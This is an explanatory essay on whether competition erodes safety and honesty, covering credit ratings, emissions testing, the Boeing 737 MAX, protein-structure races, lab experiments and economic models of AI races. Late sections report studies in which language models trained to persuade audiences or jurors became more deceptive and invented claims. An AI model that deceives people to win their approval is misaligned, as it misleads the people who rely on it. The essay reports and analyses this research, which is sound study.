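A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, to D, for borrowers in default. Borrowers rated BBB− or higher are investment grade, and those below are speculative grade. Rules prevent some insurers and pension funds from holding speculative-grade bonds. Agencies once charged investors for ratings, but since the early 1970s most of their income has come from the borrowers they rate. The borrower wants a high rating, while the investor, who usually pays the agency nothing, loses money if the rating is too generous.

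For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating industry, and politicians and regulators called for more competition. Competition increased when a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

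Ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous as Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the average firm's rating was 0.19 steps higher, as if about one firm in five had moved up a step, such as from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its accounts, the increase was equivalent to about one firm in nine moving up a step. The effect was stronger for firms with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

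Ratings also became less informative. Bond investors demand a higher return from riskier borrowers, and this return was less closely related to ratings where Fitch had a larger share. The most striking result concerns defaults within three years:

| Fitch's share of ratings | Default rate of speculative-grade firms as a multiple of the investment-grade rate |
|---|---|
| 13% | 7.7 |
| 22% | 4.7 |
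| 31% | 2.2 |

Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' concern for their reputation. An honest agency gives up some business now to protect future profits, and those profits are smaller if it shares the market. This is close to the charter-value argument, with a reputation in place of a bank's charter. Reputation is also a slow check. Agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before the final repayment, so a generous rating may do no visible harm for years.

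### Objections to the ratings study

The figures in the table come from a calculation without controls for year or industry. As Fitch's share rose, the estimated default rate fell from about 2.4 to 1.0 per cent for speculative-grade firms and rose from about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent for investment-grade firms. Most of the change in the ratio of the two rates therefore came from fewer defaults among firms with poor ratings. Fitch's share was growing over time, so this may partly reflect a run of good years. With controls for year, industry and the firms' accounts, the link between ratings and defaults still weakened by nearly two-thirds. But when Becker and Milbourn allowed defaults to be harder to predict in some years and industries than in others, the estimated effect was about half as large and only weakly significant. The data included fewer than 200 defaults.

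Another objection is that Fitch did not enter industries at random. If it grew fastest in thriving industries, ratings might have risen because the firms were safer. Becker and Milbourn found no clear relationship between Fitch's share and an industry's debt or profits. Fitch also did not seem to prefer industries where defaults were hard to predict, since accounting figures predicted them about as well where it had a large share as elsewhere. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question with the same measure of competition and a correction for Fitch's non-random entry.

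They also predicted Fitch's later share in each industry from its 1995 share, because its share tended to grow fastest where it had started smallest. Estimates based on these predictions were larger than the main ones, but could still be misleading if the industries where Fitch started small were changing in other ways.

Borrowers' shopping around for the best rating can't easily explain the results for Moody's and S&P, because both agencies rate almost every American corporate bond, whether or not the borrower pays. The bonds that Fitch rated also tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two agencies, the opposite of the pattern across industries.

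Market share is an imperfect measure of competition here too. Fitch grew partly by buying smaller agencies in 2000, which raised its share but reduced the number of agencies. Becker and Milbourn found similar results for rating levels when they left out 2000.

The effect may depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a seemingly more lenient agency, gained share. When S&P began to rate insurance companies in competition with A.M. Best, ratings became more informative, according to a study by Doherty and colleagues that Becker and Milbourn cite. The evidence that competition made corporate ratings worse is fairly good, but it doesn't show that competition worsens all ratings.

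### Competition between operators and competition between inspectors

Reactor owners cannot choose a more lenient regulator. The NRC applies the same rules to all of them, however hard they compete, and can order any reactor to shut down. Drivers in New York, by contrast, can choose who inspects their car, so competition affects how strictly stations apply the standard. An inspector may catch an airline that neglects maintenance, but has a reason not to if inspectors are competing for the airline's business.

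What inspectors gain or lose from being strict matters more than whether they are private. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) belongs to the companies it inspects, but they want it to find faults because an accident at one company's plant could lead the others to lose theirs. By contrast, an emissions-testing station that passes a dirty car harms people who will never know which station was responsible.

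The effect of competition also depends on who pays. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found competition improved the work of stock analysts. Investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and soon learn whether the forecasts were right. Neither is true of credit ratings. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends". Even investors may not want strict ratings, because a downgrade lowers the value of bonds they already own.

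A government that relies on private inspectors, whether of cars, bonds or AI systems, can set a minimum standard for the inspectors too. New York audited every testing station at least once in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but stations facing more competition were still more lenient with older cars. Making the test harder to cheat may have done more, since nearby competitors had no measurable effect on the results of cars allowed only one unset indicator.

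## Races to be first: the Boeing 737 MAX and structural biology

In a race, the reward depends on who finishes first, so people may rush even if they would all prefer to work carefully. Competition between emissions-testing stations is different, because a station that loses a driver today may win another tomorrow.

### What another month of checking costs

When firms compete on price, safety costs money, which a firm with wide margins can afford. In a race, safety also takes time. Suppose a research team has a result worth 80 and could raise its value to 82 by checking it for another month. The first team to publish gets the full value, and the second gets half. If a rival has a 2 per cent chance of publishing during that month, waiting is worth 82 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.5) = 81.2 on average, so the team should keep checking. If the chance is 10 per cent, waiting is worth only 77.9, so the team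 should publish now. The break-even chance is just under 5 per cent. Extra money helps only if the team can use it to run some checks in parallel.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, modelled this choice for two scientists working on the same problem. Each decides how long to work, *m*, and longer work gives higher quality, *Q*(*m*). She chooses *m* to maximise

e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*],

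where *P* is what the project would be worth if she did it perfectly, *r* discounts later rewards, *π* is her chance of finishing first, and *a* and *b* are the shares of the value that the first and second team receive. More time raises *Q* but lowers *π*. Neither scientist can see the other's progress, so neither can relax after pulling ahead.

In this model, scientists rush more if the gap between *a* and *b* is wide, if rivals tend to start at about the same time, or if a rival is more likely to be working on the problem. The project's importance, *P*, has no direct effect on timing because it multiplies the whole expression. But important projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will do their least careful work on the most important problems.

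Patents raise a similar concern. Rewarding the first inventor to file may encourage people to race to the patent office instead of refining the invention, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

### How Boeing updated the 737

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's only large rival in passenger jets, launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul aircraft with engines that burned less fuel. Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft, which would have taken longer to develop. In August 2011 it decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

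The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

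Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new model, the 737 MAX, without simulator training. This would save airlines money and make the aircraft easier to sell, but it gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what followed:

| Date | Event |
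|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activates unexpectedly, and finds the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume 4 seconds. |
| June 2013 | Boeing employees plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and training. |
| 2015 | A Boeing employee asks whether MCAS is vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. |
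| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later Boeing asks the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agrees. |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft. |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. |
| December 2018 | The FAA estimates that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but lets the aircraft keep flying. |
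| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing all 157 people on board. |

The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power that MCAS was using to move the tail. The captain did not record the fix in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know of it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before that crew lost control.

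### What the congressional inquiry blamed

The committee's Democratic staff collected about 600,000 pages of records and did two dozen interviews. The first of the five themes they identified was the "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo. In their view, this pressure led Boeing to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing the production line, which sometimes compromised safety.

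Senior managers on Boeing's 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to the aircraft's electronics have broken something that used to work. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for a computed airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training. In 2018 a supervisor at the 737 factory told its general manager that the military would stop production over problems like the ones he was seeing. According to the supervisor, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

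Only some of this is evidence of a race. The clock and the pressure in the factory were about time, but Boeing cut the tests to save money and wanted to avoid simulator training to make the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. A manufacturer competing on price might have done both without a deadline.

Boeing also had a great deal to lose. The crashes cost it billions of dollars, as Levin reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (2020). The charter-value argument implies that such a valuable company would be cautious, but the pressure of a race can outweigh the fear of loss if managers think a disaster is unlikely. Suppose a disaster would cost the company $20 billion, and another month of testing would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The extra month would save the company $20 million on average. If the delay costs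 $50 million in lost sales, a manager who considers only the company's money will skip the tests, and that calculation leaves out most of what the passengers stand to lose.

### Explanations other than competition

One could argue that Boeing faced too little competition rather than too much. An airline unhappy with Boeing could turn only to Airbus, and changing manufacturers means retraining pilots and waiting for new aircraft, so airlines' freedom to leave was a weak restraint on Boeing. But more manufacturers would not have helped airlines avoid a defect they did not know about. Having only two manufacturers may also have intensified the rivalry, since almost every order Boeing lost went to Airbus.

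Delegated certification is another possible cause. The FAA authorises some Boeing employees to check Boeing's designs on its behalf. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39 per cent of those who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four cases in which such employees failed to represent the FAA's interests on the 737 MAX. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists about lightning protection on Boeing's 787, so weak oversight did not depend on the race with the A320neo.

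But weak oversight does not explain why anyone wanted to play down MCAS. The most plausible explanation is that competition supplied much of the motive and the FAA failed to stop Boeing from acting on it. The FAA's rules may also have been inadequate, since its staff reviewed the certification of MCAS after the first crash and concluded in a draft report that Boeing had complied with the regulations.

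Management choices mattered too. Airbus was in the same contest and also put new engines on an older design, but the A320neo had no comparable crashes. Competition did not force Boeing to rely on one sensor, and after the crashes Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and recommended simulator training. But Airbus had moved first and was updating a newer aircraft than the 737, so it may have been under less pressure. With only two companies to compare, we cannot separate the effects of pressure and management.

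The committee attributed the crashes to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from its management and inadequate oversight by the FAA. It gave competition a secondary role, as a pressure behind some of these failures.

### Official findings since 2020

Later official findings concern Boeing's conduct more than the effect of competition. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need, which supports the view that avoiding simulator training was a central motive. The company agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against Boeing at the department's request, after the two sides reached a new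 agreement.

Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report in December 2022. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS had contributed, but objected that the investigators had given too little attention to the crew's response.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it in place. The safety board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that the FAA had not enforced its rules effectively. The accident did not involve MCAS, which suggests that Boeing's safety problems went beyond the decisions it made while catching up with the A320neo.

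### What an accident inquiry can show

Investigators can establish what people knew and when, and sometimes why they acted. According to the notes of the June 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Few statistical studies have such direct evidence of motive.

But investigators cannot tell from one disaster how much competition raises the risk of others. Suppose 90 out of 100 aircraft programmes run under heavy schedule pressure, and the pressure has no effect on safety. If ten programmes end in disaster, investigators will find heavy pressure in about nine of them, and it will look like a cause. To measure its effect, they would need to compare programmes under more and less pressure, including those that ended well. Hindsight can also make details such as a countdown clock seem sinister after a crash.

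### Racing to publish protein structures

Hill and Stein could make such comparisons because they studied thousands of scientific projects, whatever their outcome. Scientists get most of the credit for a discovery by publishing it first, and people have long complained that this makes them rush. Darwin objected that naming a species after its first discoverer encouraged "hasty and careless work".

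Hill and Stein chose structural biology, whose researchers work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. A scientist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. She can usually get a better structure by spending longer on the crystal or the model. Journals require her to deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

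The archive provides an objective measure of how well scientists did their work, which most fields lack. Hill and Stein combined three scores into a quality index: the level of detail in the X-ray data, how well the model predicts data that the scientist set aside while building it, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so scientists cannot inflate them. It also records the dates when a team collected its X-ray data and deposited the structure, and the gap between them shows how long the later stages took.

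Competition was harder to measure. Hill and Stein could identify past races, in which a second team had deposited nearly the same protein before the first team's structure became public. But scientists respond to the races they expect, including many that never happen. The model predicts that scientists expect more competition for important proteins, so Hill and Stein estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite the resulting paper. They based these predictions on facts available before the project began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Actual citations would have been a worse guide, because they also reflect the quality of the work and the scientists' fame.

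The main comparison is between proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted importance, among about 16,000 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories. About 6 per cent of the less important proteins were in a race, and the figure was 3.8 percentage points higher for the more important ones. Scientists also completed the structures of the more important proteins about two and a half months faster, when a structure typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. A fall of that size would take an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter.

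The same scientist's structures were also about 0.5 standard deviations worse for the more important proteins, so the pattern isn't just a result of careless scientists preferring those proteins. In this comparison, the difference in speed shrank to about a month and a half and was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for lower quality is stronger than the evidence that scientists saved time. The dates also leave out the time spent growing crystals, where much of the rushing may occur.

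### Scientists with less to gain from being first

Important proteins might also be harder to work on. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each structure, which strongly predicts its quality, the estimated effect fell by only about a tenth. But size may not capture everything that makes a protein difficult.

They therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible and share the results. These scientists care less about being first. Only 19 per cent of their structures appeared in a journal article, compared with 83 per cent of those from other laboratories.

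Hill and Stein compared how quality changed with importance within each group. They did not compare the groups' average quality, which would be misleading because the structural-genomics groups chose smaller and simpler proteins. As an invented example, suppose that quality falls by 0.7 standard deviations between less and more important proteins in ordinary laboratories, and by 0.3 in structural-genomics groups. If important proteins are equally hard for both, difficulty can explain 0.3 of the fall in ordinary laboratories, which leaves 0.4 to attribute to competition.

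In the real data, quality fell more steeply with a protein's importance in ordinary laboratories than in structural-genomics groups. Ordinary laboratories also finished important proteins faster, while structural-genomics groups took slightly longer over them. This is what we would expect if scientists take more care over important proteins when they aren't worried about losing a race.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, randomly varying how much competition they described. Researchers said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they expected strong competition. People may not behave as they say they would, but random assignment rules out project difficulty as the explanation for the difference.

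This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than an accident inquiry can provide, because the study includes projects that went well, measures the quality of every project in the same way and has a comparison group with less reason to race. But no rule assigned competition to some proteins and not others, so it is not a natural experiment. Structural-genomics groups may also differ from other laboratories in ways that affect work on important proteins more, such as their equipment or choice of projects.

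The harm in structural biology is also much easier to repair than the harm from a plane crash. Other scientists usually deposit better versions of a poor structure later, which eventually restores most of the lost quality. The main cost is the repeated work. Hill and Stein estimate that replicating a typical structure costs $120,000, and that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 improving structures that others had rushed.

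We also can't assume that races reduce safety in dangerous industries by a similar amount. An aircraft manufacturer has more reason to be careful than a biologist, because it may lose billions after a crash, while she loses little if someone improves her structure later. But if the manufacturer rushes anyway and an aircraft crashes, building a better one later can't undo the harm.

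## Controlled experiments on competition and conduct

Emissions-testing stations decide where to open, and biologists decide which proteins to study, so both partly choose how much competition they face. In an experiment, researchers can assign competition at random. If they put a random half of 400 people into a contest and let the rest work alone, the two groups will differ only by chance in honesty, need for money and any other trait. A gap in behaviour larger than chance would explain must come from a difference in how the researchers treated the two groups.

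However, laboratory tasks differ greatly from a firm's decisions about safety. Participants usually decide alone, within minutes and for a few pounds. Engineers and managers take months to decide whether to cut an aircraft's testing, a regulator may overrule them, and the decision can kill people. Researchers are not allowed to put anyone in such danger, so they measure related behaviour, such as cheating, generosity or willingness to harm an outsider for money. Their experiments can show whether competition changes how people behave, but not how much it would change a safety budget.

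### Money or a mouse

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) tested whether people would cause real harm for money. Participants in Bonn watched a video of mice being gassed and then chose between €10 and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Of the people who decided alone, 46 per cent took the €10, while 72 per cent of sellers in the bargaining version were willing to accept €10 or less. When several buyers and sellers traded together, the price of a mouse's life fell sharply. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

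But people who decided alone chose only once, while the others bargained for ten rounds. Falk and Szech judged each seller by the lowest price they would accept in any round. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of giving in during any one round has a 65 per cent chance of giving in at least once in ten.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Participants in Zurich could either take up to 20 francs or have the researchers donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India.

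| Share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one round without a market to ten rounds with one gives nearly the same gap that Falk and Szech found. When the number of rounds was the same, the market made no significant difference. Some of the effect of repetition comes from judging each person by their least generous choice. Judged by their median choice, about 57 per cent of participants in both ten-round groups would give up the donation, which is still more than in one round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another.

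Each group had only about 100 people, so the ten-round results are compatible with the market lowering the share by as much as 7 percentage points or raising it by as much as 17. Bartling and colleagues therefore do not claim that markets never erode morals. This version also tests bargaining more than competition, because a seller who bargains with a single buyer has no rival. Bartling and colleagues did not repeat Falk and Szech's larger market, which did have rivals.

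### One question, 45 experiments

The mouse experiment might have come out differently with another kind of harm or number of rounds. To find out how much such choices matter, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, had many teams independently design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They advertised on mailing lists and social media and invited 102 teams. They received 95 designs and drew 50 at random, of which 45 went ahead. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs, about 400 to each, half with competition and half without. The teams had to register their analyses in advance and the organisers reported every result, so nobody could leave out an unwelcome one, as some researchers on bank competition may have done.

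The designs had little in common. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned 10p for each. Those in the competition group got another 70p if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. The team measured how much people exaggerated. In another, people in a group of 25 competed for £10 by positioning the most sliders on a screen, and everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity. A third team gave out symbolic medals for a coding task and then let participants raise or lower each other's earnings.

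On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. Huber and colleagues found a Cohen's *d* of −0.085, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.147 to −0.022. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual behaviour, and by convention even 0.2 is a small effect. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a *d* of −0.085 means that about 53 per cent of the people in competition behaved worse than the average person outside it, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

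The effect varied much more between designs than chance would explain. Eight designs showed statistically significant harm at the usual 5 per cent level and two showed a significant benefit, when chance alone would produce about one of each. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the size of the average effect. If those true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten, however many people took part. A single new experiment of this kind could easily give any result between −0.48 and 0.31, so the mouse experiment could not have settled the question even with equal numbers of rounds.

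It is hard to say which features of a design matter. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the 26 designs in which misconduct helped people win, as in the puzzle task, and the other 19, in which it did not, as in the slider task, though one would expect competition to do more harm in the first group. Whether misconduct helped, the type of behaviour and the presence of a cash prize together explained at most 6 per cent of the variation. With so few designs of each kind, though, Huber and colleagues could have missed a real difference.

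The average effect is also less certain than one might expect from the number of participants. Before the experiments ran, the teams rated each other's designs, and the better-rated half, analyzed separately, showed no clear effect of competition. In four designs, people dropped out at noticeably different rates with and without competition. The estimated average effect for the other 41 was about −0.065.

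Huber and colleagues warn that laboratory or field experiments might give different results. Their participants competed online against anonymous strangers for at most 15 minutes and earned about £3 on average. No jobs or companies were at stake, and the rules excluded any risk of physical or psychological harm.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a choice that is closer to a decision about safety. Two players race to develop AI and choose between safe development and a faster but risky alternative. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round, so players cannot tell when it will stop. The main finding is that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe development. This resembles the behaviour of a failing bank that takes large risks in the hope of recovering.

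### Language models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, experimented on AI language models instead of people. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated customers, played by another model given a different biography for each, commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model to write pitches more like the winning one. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories.

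They used two small, freely available models, Qwen and Llama, and instructed both to stay truthful. Afterwards, a further model compared new messages with the original facts, 1,024 for each task. The table shows the results of the second version of the training:

| Task and model | Share of contests won against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
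|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. On social media, both models also encouraged harmful behaviour more often, and in elections they used more populist rhetoric, which El and Zou count as misconduct, although not everyone would.

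The abstract gives relative increases, which make the changes look larger. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent, from about 17 of 1,024 posts to 49. That is still far more than chance would explain. The 14 per cent rise in Llama's deceptive sales pitches is much less certain. In three checks, the checking model flagged 18, 26 and 26 pitches before training and 28, 26 and 26 after it, so the whole increase comes from one check. The abstract also pairs this rise with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but that gain came from the simpler version of the training, which increased deceptive pitches by only 5.7 per cent.

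The results also depend on how the audience is described. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers, voters and readers described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The training still helped the models win. On average, deceptive sales pitches increased by 18 per cent and populist rhetoric by 19 per cent, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6 per cent.

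Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained one's in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons, so training made the pitches more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers. But the participants, like the simulated customers, could not check the pitches. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A buyer who received a case made of something else could return it and write a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that training on feedback from real users, who can penalise invented claims, might produce less deception.

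### Persuasion without a rival

El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones but did not vary the number or strength of a model's rivals, so their results cannot separate the effect of competition from that of rewarding a model for persuading people. A later experiment suggests that the reward alone can be enough. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, with no opposing lawyer. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward depended only on how far a simulated juror moved towards conviction.

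When the juror initially put the chance of a conviction at 10 per cent, the smaller of the two main models raised it to 59 per cent before training and 96 per cent after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also became worse at recognising their own inventions, so not all of these claims were deliberate deception.

Wei and colleagues then reduced the reward each time another model detected a misleading or coercive tactic. This cut the smaller model's use of such tactics by more than half, but limited the improvement in its persuasiveness to 27 per cent. So a company can train a model to be more honest, but it may lose some persuasive power, which it may be reluctant to give up if its rivals keep theirs.

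A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train a model the same way and get the same deception. Competition would add to the problem if it made companies train harder for persuasion or skip the penalty, but neither study tests whether it does. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tests competition more directly by comparing each of 12 leading models with and without rivals in a simulated business. It does not train the models to win.

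These models differ from a company choosing a safety budget because they have no profits to protect and do not decide how much testing to pay for. The company also decides whether to reward persuasion at all, and which kinds to forbid. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages, OpenAI's service rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

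### Why a small average effect can matter in a market

The average effect of competition is close to zero in both the experiments with people and the bank studies, but the results vary with the setting. The two averages are not directly comparable, since the experiments concern minor misconduct by individuals and the bank studies concern the stability of banks.

A small average effect on individuals can become a large effect in a market. Experimenters choose who takes part and weight everyone's behaviour equally, whereas customers can switch to whichever firm they prefer. If nine of ten equal-sized firms become no less safe under competition, while the tenth cuts its safety spending and lowers its price, the average firm hardly changes. But if the tenth firm then wins half the market, half of all customers will be using the less safe product.

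The same process can also improve safety. When American states lifted their limits on bank branches, business moved to banks with smaller loan losses. Whether safety improves or worsens depends on what customers can see and what they want. Many New York drivers wanted a lenient emissions test, and El and Zou's simulated customers could not tell whether a pitch was true. El and Zou's training worked much like a market with such customers, because it kept the winning message and discarded the other, whether or not the winner was honest.

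## Economic models of competition among AI developers

Researchers can't randomly assign AI developers to compete or not, and there are too few developers for statistical studies like those of banks. Economists have therefore written mathematical models of an AI race, which show what follows if their assumptions hold. None of the models below uses data on how AI developers behave, so their results are not evidence of what these companies do. The models are useful mainly for showing which facts about the industry would matter.

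### A race in which caution costs speed

Later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

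A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all *n* teams choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* on average, so the team gains ε*se*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n* on average. The gain and the cost are equal when

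*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams makes each team less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, but the gain from cutting corners stays the same, so teams choose less safety.

Information can also raise the risk. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
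|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions because it will probably lose otherwise. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because if it were more careful, the runner-up would have a reason to take more risk and overtake it. With a lead of 1 or more, it can choose complete safety.

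Adding teams can make disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability, and if skill matters much more than recklessness. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In the 2013 model, a team can be as careful as it likes if it accepts a lower score. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a budget. Each firm divides scarce resources between safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely, and speed, which raises its chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry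 spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical market size above which firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In smaller markets, a firm expects to gain from achieving it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 200, and AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing one, whoever builds it. Achieving AGI is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 on average, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if rivals will build it anyway, a firm that stays out still faces an expected loss of 80. Joining the race with a one-in-three chance of winning adds an expected gain of 20, which reduces that loss to 60.

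Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit such firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026). The article comes from the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

The expected loss of 80 is the same whether or not the firm joins, so it does not affect the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a race in which the winner takes everything and the loser is at its mercy. But this holds only if joining does not make a catastrophe more likely. If one more competitor raised the chance from 40 to 50 per cent in the example, joining would bring an expected loss of about 83, and the firm would do better to stay out. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore restrain a firm that believes joining would raise the risk.

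Giving firms more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of competitors. When there are few, firms may use the extra resources to improve safety as well as speed, so limiting computing power could make AGI more dangerous. Above a critical number of competitors, extra resources increase the risk instead.

According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that if one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too. A public project that puts safety first could have the same effect. Firms may ask for regulation out of self-interest, since a rule that binds all of them reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

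### How much faster a race might go

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimated the size of these effects in a hypothetical race between three AI developers. (This Gan is Li Gan, not the author of the study of Texas thrifts.) The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

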